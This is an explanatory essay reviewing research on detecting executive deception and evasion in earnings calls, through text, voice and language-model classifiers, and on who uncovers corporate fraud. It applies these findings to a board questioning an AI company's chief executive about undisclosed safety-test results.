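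Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, raise the same doubt about Larcker and Zakolyukina's cues, and suggest that some may reflect the executives' personal styles. Their review covers many kinds of deceptive writing, and the cues often reverse from one kind to another. In several laboratory studies liars used "I" less, but writers of fake hotel reviews used it more. Fake positive reviews contained extra positive words and fake negative reviews contained extra negative words, which suggests that the word choice reflected the review's message rather than the act of lying. Gröndahl and Asokan found no evidence of a style of deception that holds across topics.

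Comparing remarks within one company avoids some of these problems, because the company and its industry stay the same. *Which Spoken Language Markers Identify Deception in High-Stakes Settings?* took this approach and found that executives' remarks about matters later restated differed from their other remarks in many features of wording and voice. But the two sets of remarks also differed in subject, which could explain some of those differences, and a study of one company can't show which cues would work at others.

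### A test against public information

To find out whether executives' words reveal anything new, researchers need to compare them with what investors could already see. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) did this in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* They began with 8,903 filings between 2005 and 2024 in which companies told the SEC that investors should no longer rely on earlier accounts. Most of these companies had no available transcript from the previous year, and further checks reduced the sample to 109 calls, typically held about three months before the filing. The researchers matched each call with two control calls, 218 in total, from companies that had no such filing. The control calls came from the same quarter and, in most cases, the same industry.

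Their text model weighted each word by how often it appeared in the call and how rare it was in other calls. For comparison, they built a model that did not use the transcripts, but relied on facts such as the company's size, age, losses and growth, whether it had filed a report late, and whether it had changed its auditor. They never split a company's calls between training and test data, so neither model was tested on a company it had been trained on.

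| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the call | 0.628 |
| Public company information | 0.651 |
| Words, without cases tied to shell-company mergers | 0.562 |

The words predicted restatements better than chance, with a 95% interval from 0.555 to 0.702. But public information did slightly better, and adding the words to it produced no detectable gain. Larcker and Zakolyukina's comparison could not have shown this, because it tested words against accounting models instead of testing whether words add anything for an investor who has both.

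Much of the text model's success came from detecting a type of restatement that has little to do with deception. Special-purpose acquisition companies are shells that raise money on the stock market and then merge with a private business, taking it public without the usual share offering. They often issue warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. In April 2021, SEC staff issued a statement on accounting for these warrants, and a wave of restatements followed. The model was best at detecting restatements about warrants and similar instruments, with an AUROC of 0.82. When Efe and colleagues removed all shell-company cases and refitted the model, its AUROC fell to 0.562, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.64 that includes chance. For restatements about revenue, which Larcker and Zakolyukina treated as among the most serious, the original model scored 0.56, although there were only 16 such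 cases.

The model associated restatements with words such as "investigation" and "audit", but also "cannabis" and "hydrogen". It associated other companies with words such as "billion" and "repurchases". Such words can indicate that a company is young and in a risky industry without indicating whether its executives are honest. For 36 of the cases, Efe and colleagues also had calls from two to three years before the filing, and the model scored about as well on those (0.57) as on the call just before the filing (0.58).

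Efe and colleagues measured how far each call departed from the company's own earlier calls, a change that a director who knows the executives might hope to notice. In the 49 cases with enough history, this measure did not separate companies about to restate from the others. In an unplanned check on 23 cases, calls two to three years before the filing did stand out, with an AUROC of 0.80. The accounting may have gone wrong at that point, but 23 cases are too few to establish this.

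Words may still help predict restatements. When Efe and colleagues refitted their models on repeated resamples of the data, the 95% interval for the gain in AUROC from adding words ran from −0.05 to 0.11. A gain of 0.11 would raise the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.76, which would matter to an investor screening thousands of companies. The study also leaves open whether words give some warning of deliberate fraud, because most restatements correct errors and the study did not test Larcker and Zakolyukina's word categories. Given these results, anyone selling a deception score should have to show that it predicts better than a list of young, loss-making companies.

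### When the software knows who is speaking

Unlike word counts, a large language model can take context into account. Efe and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model the full transcripts, with company and personal names removed, and asked it whether a restatement would follow. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.665, and adding them to the public information raised the AUROC by 0.069, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.13. This was the only gain from text whose interval excluded zero.

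But the model could often tell which company a transcript came from even with the names removed. When Efe and colleagues asked it, it gave the exact ticker (the company's stock market code) for 66% of the transcripts. Given only the company's name and the date of the call, it scored 0.651 at predicting restatements, nearly as well as with the whole transcript. The model came out in 2026, after the restatements, so it may have learned about them in training. Most of the gain from the transcript remained after the researchers adjusted for the name-only score, so the transcript may still have helped, but the interval around that gain then included zero. A fair test would need a model trained only on material from before each restatement.

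Detecting deception in general also remains unreliable, even with better software. Loconte and colleagues combined results from 3,653 deception classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74% where half the statements are deceptive. Large language models did no better than older methods. Classifiers did worse on datasets they had not learned from, and researchers had tested fewer than a quarter of them this way. Where nine-tenths of statements belonged to one class, average accuracy was 84%, below the 90% achieved by always guessing the larger class.

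### Scoring an AI executive on safety

Nobody has a collection of AI executives' safety statements with reliable labels for which were deceptive. To build one, researchers would need many cases in which they knew both whether the claim was true and what the speaker believed. Efe and colleagues had 109 restatements and still could not tell whether the wording of a call identified them barely better than guessing or moderately well. The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies, so a classifier trained on their executives could do well just by recognising the speaker. A general language model would probably recognise the executives too, and might base its answer on what journalists have written about them.

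A formula borrowed from earnings calls would not solve this problem, because ordinary safety terms can count as signs of deception. Suppose a chief executive tells the board, "Our security team carefully challenged the model." Larcker and Zakolyukina's list of extremely positive words includes anything beginning with "secur", "careful" or "challeng", so this sentence contains three of them and makes the chief executive look more deceptive. Their list of extremely negative words includes "harm" and anything beginning with "danger", "threat" or "fail". A finance chief who frankly described a failed safety test would use many of these words, and so would look more deceptive under the enforcement formula.

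The formula would also miss omissions, which may be the failure of candour that a board finds hardest to notice. When a chief executive leaves out something like the April finding in the earlier example, the rest of the presentation may be accurate, confidently delivered and worded no differently from an honest one. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed were about fabricated statements, so a board can learn little from them about how software would cope with omissions.

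There is no evidence that the enforcement formula for chief executives works as well on safety as it did on accounts. If it did, a director who saw a 30% chance that an executive was not being candid should raise that to 52% after an alarm. Without that evidence, the director should stay at 30%, and should not take a low score as reassurance.

Transcripts can still help the director. Gröndahl and Asokan recommend comparing what different texts say instead of looking for a deceptive style. Software could collect everything the chief executive has told the board, employees and the public about a model's safety tests, and flag claims that conflict or that changed without acknowledgment between March and May. The director could then ask about each one.

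## Voice, evasive answers and how analysts respond

A transcript leaves out how an executive sounded, and models that count words don't measure whether an answer addressed the question. Analysts on a live call can notice both, and those who get to ask a question can press for a better answer.

### Signs of discomfort in the voice

Hobson, Mayew and Venkatachalam (2012), in *Analyzing Speech to Detect Financial Misreporting*, tested whether chief executives sound uncomfortable when they discuss accounts that later prove wrong. They measured cognitive dissonance, the discomfort they later asked auditors to look for. They used Layered Voice Analysis, a commercial program from Nemesysco that scores a speaker's emotions from a recording.

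The researchers first tested the program in a laboratory on people who had misreported and people who had told the truth. Its scores for the early part of each recording, when the discomfort should be greatest, tended to rise with four other measures of dissonance. The researchers then analyzed 1,572 earnings calls from 2007 and found that high scores for chief executives were associated with later restatements over irregularities.

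Hobson and colleagues put the accuracy of their voice test at 11% better than chance, about the same as for models that use only accounting figures. The voice scores also added predictive power beyond those figures. On a generous reading, "11% better than chance" means 11 percentage points above 50%, so the test classifies 61% of both honest and dishonest executives correctly. A positive result would then raise a 30% suspicion of dishonesty to 40%. If the phrase means 11% more than 50%, the test is right 55.5% of the time, and a positive result would raise the same suspicion to only 35%.

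It is unclear what the program measures. Nemesysco keeps the program's workings secret, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot explain how it would detect dissonance or rule out that it responded to some other emotion. Mayew and Venkatachalam used the same program in a related study. *Money Talks*, a critique from Stockholm University, dismisses that study's results as void because the technology "cannot measure emotions conveyed by voice". If the critique is right, the link with restatements could still be real, but nobody would know what caused it or whether to expect it in calls from another year.

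An honest chief executive may feel very uncomfortable reporting a failed safety test, so even a perfect measure of discomfort would not show whether an executive is lying.

Executives can also learn to control their voices. Smith School of Business' *The Hidden Message in What Executives Say* describes an experiment in which MBA students played managers addressing investors, first normally and then while trying to keep emotion out of their voices. They succeeded, but when they did, listeners found them less natural, less competent and less trustworthy. In *The Acoustic Camouflage Phenomenon*, Dungrani and Dungrani (2026) report that adding voice features to a text model that predicted severe financial setbacks reduced the share of setbacks it caught from 66% to 47%, which they attribute to media training.

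### Finding the non-answers

Evasion is easier to identify than lying, because a reader needs only the question and the answer. *Non-answers during conference calls* (Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2019) started with 1,796 responses from executives. Two online workers read each response, marked any non-answer and copied out the shortest phrase that showed it. Research assistants settled disagreements. The researchers used 1,296 of the responses to write search patterns for non-answers and kept the other 500 to test them.

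| Kind of non-answer | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | "We do not disclose these numbers" | 8.2% |
| Unable | "I do not know" | 3.6% |
| After the call | "We could take that off-line" | 0.2% |

The published error rates imply that 71 of the 500 test responses were non-answers. The patterns found 56 of them and wrongly flagged 39 other responses. The patterns were therefore 89% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would have been 86% accurate. They missed "We are not at liberty to share that right now" because the researchers had not listed "share" as a word for disclosing. They wrongly flagged an executive who said "I don't know if you want to provide any additional color" while passing the question to a colleague.

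Search patterns also miss people who answer a different question or only part of the one they were asked. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) describes a journalist asking a Delta Air Lines finance chief how many passengers the airline had banned in the previous week for refusing to wear masks. He replied, "Not a huge number, but a number."

Gow and colleagues ran the patterns on about two million responses from 2002 to 2015 and flagged 11% of them, an average of between three and four per call. The rate varied little between industries, from 9% in energy and materials to 13% in telecommunications and health care.

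Much of the variation had to do with what the analyst asked. Questions that named a product or organisation were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a non-answer, and questions about future performance were about 6 points more likely. The gap for questions about future performance widened by another point when the company was about to sell shares or bonds, when investors are more likely to sue over forecasts. Companies with more competitors also gave more non-answers. In a later version of the study, Gow and colleagues found that executives often avoided questions about performance, but less often when the news was good.

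Non-answers are a weak indicator of a company's prospects. Companies that were about to become more profitable gave fewer of them, but the difference was too small for a board to notice in one chief executive. A typical difference in future profitability (one standard deviation) corresponded to a change of at most four non-answers per thousand questions.

Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010) found in *Does Silence Speak?* that investors treat executives' silence as bad news. In *Analysis of earnings calls*, which draws on 1.2 million answers, Wöbbeking reports that share prices fall shortly after executives dodge questions, and that investors then pay more to insure against a further fall. The underlying study, *Let me get back to you* (2022), used 1,364 three-word phrases to identify the non-answers. A fall in the share price shows that investors dislike not getting an answer, but it doesn't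 show that the executive was hiding anything.

### Declining to answer is not deceiving

An executive may have good reasons to refuse to answer a question. In May 2020, according to Overfelt, the chief executive of Monster Beverage declined to tell analysts how the company would respond to a new rival, because the rival would have heard the answer too. US fair-disclosure rules require companies to give material information to all investors at once, which probably explains why so few executives offer to answer after the call. The head of an AI company might refuse to explain in public how testers got around a model's safeguards, because the explanation would help attackers.

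Listeners who hear an open refusal also know that they have not been told. Suppose a director asks whether anyone has found a way around the safeguards since March, and the chief executive has read the testers' report from April. "I can't discuss that until our lawyers have seen it" withholds the fact without deceiving anyone, if it is true. "I don't know" would be a lie, and "The model passed its review in March" would be a palter (a true statement used to mislead) if the chief executive meant it to reassure. Search patterns would not distinguish the lie from an honest admission of ignorance, and would not flag the palter at all.

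Most of the reasons for refusing to answer an analyst do not apply to a director, who can inspect company records and must keep them confidential. A chief executive might still need time to find the answer, or might reasonably keep legal advice from a director who has a conflict of interest. But a chief executive who refuses to answer the board needs to give a reason, which the directors can then judge.

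### How well language models label evasion

*EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise the subtler kinds of evasion. It classes an answer as direct if it fully addresses the core of the question, intermediate if it gives related information but sidesteps the point, and fully evasive if it refuses, ignores the question or goes off topic. The test set has 1,000 human-labelled answers, a third in each class.

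The researchers scored models out of 100 on how many of the answers in each class they found and how often they were right when they used its label. Eva-4B, a small model the researchers trained for the task, scored 84.9. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.6, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.4 and GPT-5.2 scored 80.9. Companies have since released stronger general models, but disagreement between people about the labels limits what a higher score would mean. When a second person labelled 100 of the answers, the two people agreed on 89, and 10 of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate class.

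Eva-4B did best on fully evasive answers, with a score of 92. Such answers are rarer on real calls than in the test set, so a larger share of its "fully evasive" labels would be wrong. If 92% of those labels are right when a third of answers are fully evasive, about 75% would be right when only 11% are.

About half of Eva-4B's errors were direct answers that it labelled intermediate, typically because the executive had hedged. One executive, asked whether something would still happen, replied "We do expect it to occur soon", and the model classified this as evasive. The same error would penalise a head of testing who accurately described uncertain results. A chief executive who falsely said "Yes, it passed every test" would get the label "direct", because the labels describe whether an answer addresses the question, not whether it is true.

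### A strong result from audio

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to Me*, report much better predictions from sound than Hobson and colleagues did. They tried to predict from recordings of earnings calls whether the company would tell the SEC within 24 months that it would file an annual or quarterly report late. The recordings covered 1,039 calls by 548 companies, and the financial media company AlphaStreet had posted them on YouTube. Companies gave the SEC such a notice after 212 of the calls.

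A language model filled in a checklist of 45 yes-or-no items on the text of up to eight exchanges per call, such as whether the manager gave a number or refused to answer. The researchers processed the sound with Moshi, an AI model trained on spoken conversation, which converts each moment of audio into a list of numbers. They trained a small network to predict late filings from those numbers and tested it on companies outside the training data.

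| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Checklist (text) | 0.553 |
| Length of the call | 0.71 |
| Audio | 0.902 |
| Audio and checklist | 0.897 |
| Audio, with the moments of each call shuffled | 0.830 |
| Audio, reassigned to the wrong calls | 0.483 |

The audio figure comes from the best of three runs. On average, audio alone scored 0.847, and audio with the checklist scored 0.893.

A late filing is weak evidence of deception. A company can miss a deadline because its auditor resigned, it just completed a merger or its finance department is short-staffed. The late report can also be filed up to two years after the call and may cover a period that had not begun when the executives spoke, in which case they could not have been lying about those results.

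Chen and Zhang interpret the signal as evasiveness that shows in managers' delivery rather than in their words. But nobody labelled the recordings for evasiveness, and the checklist, the only direct measure of it, did little better than guessing. Chen and Zhang chose Moshi because it can represent the timing of questions and replies, yet most of the signal survived when they shuffled each call, which destroyed that timing. Averaging the sound over the whole call worked almost as well as the full method (0.898). Much of the signal therefore seems to come from something present throughout the recording. It might be the managers' tone, but it could also be the quality of the phone line or the number of people speaking.

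Call length alone distinguished late filers from other companies with an AUROC of 0.71, which suggests that the two groups differ in ways that have nothing to do with candour. Small companies with few analysts may have shorter calls, cheaper recordings and more trouble meeting deadlines. Chen and Zhang report comparisons with call length, but not with company size, losses or a change of auditor. Efe and colleagues found that such public facts predicted restatements at least as well as the words of a call did.

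Chen and Zhang regard the last row of the table as decisive because the signal vanished when they paired recordings with the wrong calls. This shows that the signal is specific to each recording, but it cannot show that the signal comes from how the managers answered, because the swap also separates each recording from its company.

Late filers are also overrepresented in the sample. The researchers sought out every call in AlphaStreet's catalogue that preceded a late filing or restatement, so late filers account for 20% of the sample but only about 3% of the 6,641 calls in the catalogue. An AUROC of 0.897 could mean, for example, that the test catches 81% of late filers and wrongly flags 19% of the others. About 53% of the calls it flagged in the sample would then come from late filers, compared with only 13% in the catalogue.

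The result is strong enough to justify a better test, in which late filers are matched with other companies on size, losses and recording quality, and people label which answers are evasive. Until that test is done, a director has no reason to treat a high score as a sign that a chief executive is hiding something.

### What analysts do with the signals

Some analysts press executives. Mayew, Sethuraman and Venkatachalam (2020) found that analysts with less favourable views had longer conversations with managers than bullish analysts did, with more back-and-forth and a more negative tone. Share prices moved with both the analyst's tone and the pitch of the manager's voice.

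A hostile question may be a poor way to get information, however. Gow and colleagues found more non-answers to questions that were negative, complex or uncertain, or that asked for more detail. Larcker, in Overfelt's account, thinks people close up when attacked, and gives the example of an analyst who remarks on a company's poor record in research and then asks for an explanation. The tone may not be the cause, since analysts also ask more negative questions when executives have bad news to avoid, but asking neutrally does no harm.

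The best evidence on whether suspicion would help analysts comes from auditors. In the experiment described earlier, auditors found more of the frauds when told to look for discomfort, but their alarms were no more reliable. Hobson and colleagues also cite two studies in which fewer than half of audit partners noticed fraud that researchers had planted in case materials. If executives stop taking questions from analysts who raise alarms, analysts may learn not to raise them, as auditors seem to.

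Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, examined whether a speaker's style sways analysts' forecasts. Executives give each presentation only once, so Matera had a language model rewrite their opening remarks in different styles while keeping the numbers the same. He had trained prediction models on 35,203 calls about annual results, some to predict analysts' forecasts and others to predict the company's actual earnings. He then measured how much each rewrite changed the two predictions, in hundredths of a percentage point of the share price.

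| Change to the remarks | Predicted analysts' forecasts | Predicted actual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | +6 | +26 |
| More optimistic | +35 | +26 |
| More uncertain | −9 | −41 |

Analysts seem to underreact to confident language. It went with better earnings, but they raised their forecasts by less than it justified. They overreacted to optimism and gave expressions of uncertainty less than a quarter of the weight they deserved. These results are averages from a statistical model, and no analyst read the rewritten speeches. The averages cannot show how analysts respond to the few executives who sound confident about something they know is false, but they do suggest that listeners should pay more attention when an executive admits to being unsure.

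### Who gets to ask

Executives can avoid a difficult question by not calling on the person who would ask it. On a typical conference call, the company's team sees who has joined and who wants to speak, and tells the operator over a private line whom to introduce next. *Casting Conference Calls* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2025) examines 91,878 calls in five countries. In this data, about ten analysts cover the average US company, and fewer than four get to ask a question on a typical call.

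Analysts rate shares on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". An analyst's average chance of being called on during an earnings call was 38%, and each extra point on the scale raised it by about 6 percentage points. Analysts who asked more negative questions were less likely to get another turn on later calls. Losing a turn matters because analysts who asked questions made more accurate forecasts afterwards. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, had already argued that managers could reward favourable analysts by letting them ask questions.

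Companies that favoured friendly questioners later had more disappointing results and more restatements. An investor who bet against these companies and bought shares in the others around the next call would have earned 1.3% to 1.5% a month more than expected. For example, 11 analysts covered the packaging company Sealed Air in April 2007, but only those who rated it particularly highly spoke on its call. Three months later it missed expectations and its shares fell 7%.

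Friendly analysts might speak more often because they are keener to, and Cohen and colleagues could not check this because they could not obtain the lists of people who had asked for a turn. Two findings suggest instead that companies choose them. Poor returns did not follow calls that continued until nobody had more questions. Companies also favoured friendly analysts more when avoiding scrutiny would benefit the company or its executives, such as after it had only just met a profit forecast or before executives sold shares. Cohen told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that the practice is misleading but not illegal.

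### Keeping a list of unanswered questions

A chief executive cannot drop a director from the queue as easily as an analyst, but can fill most of a meeting with presentations and leave ten minutes for questions. A director can respond by keeping a list of the questions executives avoid, recording the exact question, the answer given, the reason for any refusal, and who will supply the missing information and by when. The secretary attaches the list to the minutes, and the next meeting starts with any items still open. If executives avoided directors' questions as often as analysts', a meeting with 30 questions would add about three entries.

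The list makes it easier to tell whether a chief executive doesn't know an answer or is refusing to give it. A chief executive who doesn't know whether anyone has got around the safeguards can ask the head of testing and reply within days. If the question is still open after two meetings and nobody has given a reason, the director has grounds to ask for the records or to vote against the launch. The director can do either without judging the chief executive's manner or accusing anyone of lying.

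Asking again also makes it harder for an executive to keep withholding information. If nobody asks about the safeguards, a chief executive who kept quiet about the April report can later say it did not seem important. Once a director has asked twice in writing, the chief executive has to disclose the finding, openly refuse, or give an answer that the testers' report could prove false. The minutes would then show what the chief executive told the board and when.

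A director could still close an entry too early because of a false answer. If the chief executive says that nobody has found a way around the safeguards, the question should stay on the list until the director has seen the testers' reports. The list also misses problems that no director thought to ask about, so it should include one open question for the head of testing at every meeting: "What have you found since we last met that we have not discussed?"

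## Who uncovers corporate fraud

A false answer to a director's question stands until someone produces evidence against it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traces who brought 216 alleged frauds at large US companies to light between 1996 and 2004, including the accounting scandals at WorldCom and the energy company Enron.

### How 216 cases came to light

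Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 class actions that shareholders filed in US federal courts. Law firms file these suits almost automatically after a sharp fall in a share price, so large frauds rarely go without one, but many of the suits are weak. The researchers kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million, or that concerned misconduct by outsiders such as share underwriters. They also removed 14 of the remaining 230 cases because the company could not have known that its optimistic statements would prove wrong.

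Companies almost always settle these suits without admitting wrongdoing, so the researchers could not separate deliberate fraud from gross negligence or honest mistakes.

For each case they read about 800 news articles and credited whoever first set the scandal in motion. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they picked as the start of each scandal, which suggests that those dates were usually right.

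Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, rarely announce what they have found. The researchers therefore credited short sellers with uncovering a fraud whenever short selling had risen unusually far in the three months before the news broke. This rule raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22, so most of those cases are inferred from trading. Some of the traders may have heard rumours of the fraud without doing anything to expose it.

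| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share, leaving out management and the board |
|---|---|---|
| Management or the board | 64 | – |
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% |
| Analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Journalists | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| The SEC | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

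If each case counts in proportion to the fines and settlements that followed, journalists' share rises to 24% and auditors' falls to 7%.

Management and boards exposed 30% of all the cases, but most of those disclosures followed a change of management or a financial crisis. They are therefore poor evidence that directors catch a chief executive who is still firmly in charge. The sample also leaves out any fraud that a board stopped before the public heard of it. Dyck and colleagues think boards may stop many frauds this way, so they left internal disclosures out of most of their analysis.

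Auditors and the SEC exposed almost none of the cases that did not involve misstated accounts. Outsiders or employees exposed roughly 60 such cases. The published percentages imply that auditors exposed about two of these and the SEC none, while employees exposed about ten and industry regulators about nine. In one case, shareholders alleged that CVS, the pharmacy chain, had spoken optimistically about expanding without disclosing that a shortage of pharmacists was forcing it to scale back. An AI company that concealed a failed safety test would resemble CVS more than Enron, because its accounts could be accurate.

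### Access to information and a reason to speak

The table doesn't match what lawyers or economists tend to expect. Lawyers tend to look to auditors and securities regulators to find fraud, and economists to investors with money at risk. Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard it is for each group to learn of a fraud and what each gains by revealing it.

Employees may come across a fraud in their ordinary work, while short sellers have to search filings and industry data with no assurance of finding anything. When the researchers compared the ten groups statistically, those without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to have exposed a given fraud. The gap was no longer statistically significant when larger frauds were given more weight, perhaps because outsiders have more reason to search for a large fraud. The comparison is crude because the researchers counted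 only employees and auditors as having inside access.

The evidence on rewards comes mainly from health care. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Three of the settled claims in the sample paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where companies do a great deal of business with the government, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and for how many layers of management companies had. A smaller share of suits were frivolous in health care than in other industries, which suggests that the rewards did not attract more baseless accusations.

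Most employees can expect no such reward. Of those whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or greatly changed their responsibilities. George Galatis, an engineer who exposed problems at the power company Northeast Utilities, said he would not do it again.

Exposing fraud also hurts auditors. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client by the end of that year or soon after, compared with about 15% when another outsider or an employee exposed it and a usual rate of 5% at large companies. Auditors who exposed frauds did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss. This fits researchers' suspicion that the auditors who listened to earnings calls were reluctant to raise alarms. Journalists were the exception, as those who broke a fraud story had better careers over the next three years than colleagues in similar posts, although nearly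 all the stories concerned well-known companies.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, changed some of these incentives. It barred audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, and let only audit committees made up entirely of independent directors hire and fire auditors. Auditors' share of the exposed frauds rose from 6% before the law to 24% after it (roughly 7 of 114 cases and 9 of 38). Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also collapsed in 2002, and the researchers could not tell which of these changes led to the increase.

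The law also protected employees who report fraud and required audit committees to set up a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. The share of frauds uncovered by employees went from 18% to 13%. There are too few cases to establish a real fall, but there is no sign that the protection led more employees to come forward.

In the safety review example, the testers who found a way around the model's safeguards in April have access that a director lacks, and they learned of the problem by doing their jobs. If the law only protects them from dismissal, they may still risk their careers by telling the board and gain little from it.

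### Estimating the fraud nobody finds

These shares cover only frauds that somebody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001. After Enron, all of its clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for existing problems because they could be blamed for any they missed. Journalists and short sellers were also searching Andersen's former clients for the next Enron. Nobody had expected Andersen's collapse, so executives could not have improved their behavior in anticipation of it.

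Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their calculation depends on two assumptions:

- Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to have committed fraud.
- The extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them.

If both hold, the share of former Andersen clients exposed is the true rate of fraud, and the detection rate at other companies is

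*share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed.*

The researchers did this for four measures of misconduct. Their published totals and rates imply the counts below.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud that an auditor revealed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restatement, apart from clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
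| Alleged securities fraud of any kind | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

They trust the top two rows most, because a nervous new auditor will look closely at the accounts but probably won't discover other misconduct, such as price fixing. Together those rows give a detection rate of 33% (95% interval, 24% to 45%), which implies that about two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected.

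In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that figure by the detection rate of 33.2% gives an estimate that about 10% were committing securities fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

This estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to commit fraud. If they were twice as likely, the true detection rate would be 66%. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups using data from 1998–2000, before Andersen collapsed, and found no difference on any of eight measures. Two of these measures estimate manipulation from the accounts themselves, so they do not depend on anyone having caught it.

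The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. Former Andersen clients then had about as many restatements and SEC enforcement cases as other companies, but somewhat more alleged securities fraud (a ratio of 0.63, where 1 would mean no difference). With 53 cases, that difference could easily be due to chance, but its direction is consistent with the objection.

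The estimate could also be too low or too high for other reasons. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the detection rate elsewhere was about 27%, and more fraud stays hidden than estimated. But auditors who feared Andersen's fate may have insisted on corrections that others would have thought unnecessary, which would make the estimate too high. The 10% figure also applies a detection rate taken mostly from restatements to securities fraud in general. Using the 47% rate for securities fraud specifically lowers the figure to about 7%.

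Even so, hidden misconduct on roughly this scale weakens the studies of earnings calls. Larcker and Zakolyukina had to count a call as truthful if no restatement followed. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of large companies misstated their accounts in an average year, not counting clerical errors, while only 13.5% of large companies were later caught. On those figures, nearly a third of the companies that looked clean had misstated their accounts. Many of these misstatements were probably minor or unintended, but software trained on such labels will take some deceptive calls as examples of truthful ones.

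The estimate also gives a rough base rate of deception for large companies. If 10% are deceptive, about 17% of the alarms from the 65%-accurate test described at the start would be correct. Nobody has a comparable figure for statements about AI safety.

### Tips in ordinary workplace fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, across 143 countries and territories.

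Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. The company's own internal auditors found 15%, managers' routine reviews found 13%, and outside auditors found no more than 3%. Employees sent 55% of the tips and customers sent 21%, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

Most of these cases differ greatly from a chief executive lying to the board. About 90% involved theft or misuse of the company's assets, such as false invoices, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000. The employer was the victim and usually wanted to know about the fraud, whereas a chief executive who misleads the board may be protecting a product launch that many colleagues also want. Members also chose which cases to describe, and the survey omits frauds that nobody found.

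Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees. Whistleblowers who told someone directly, rather than using a hotline or another formal channel, most often told their supervisor, which may be one reason for the difference. Telling a supervisor works well against a dishonest clerk but badly against a chief executive, to whom every supervisor ultimately answers. Even after investigators had discovered a fraud, someone alerted the board in only 25% of cases.

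ACFE also reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays. The survey has no comparison group of honest employees, so this figure is of little help in judging how useful the signs are.

### What audit committees prevent, find and correct

An audit committee deals with the outside auditor, oversees internal controls, and questions management's more difficult accounting estimates. It can prevent false statements by making executives expect hard questions, detect false statements they have already made, or respond to ones somebody else has found, for example by ordering a correction or dismissing those responsible. Most of the research counts restatements, a measure that combines all three.

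*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003) compared 159 US companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. Companies whose audit committees were more independent were no less likely to restate. Companies were much less likely to restate if their board or audit committee had an independent director with a background in accounting or finance.

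Restatement rates don't establish that experts detect problems and independent directors do not, because a company restates only if its accounts were wrong and someone found out. Suppose that 20% of companies with weak committees misstate their accounts and a quarter of those are caught, so 5% restate. If strong committees cut misstatements to 10% of companies but find 80% of them, 8% will restate, even though these committees both prevented and detected more misstatements.

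The result for financial experts is therefore probably evidence of prevention. Unless experts are worse than other directors at finding errors, fewer restatements mean there were fewer errors. But well-run companies may attract more experts, which would produce the same pattern even if the experts changed nothing. The result for independence could hide two effects that cancel out, if independent directors prevent some misstatements and uncover a larger share of the rest.

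Committees may not detect much fraud. Agrawal and Chadha point out that committees at the time typically met only two or three times a year, which gave a few outsiders little chance of finding a fraud in a large company.

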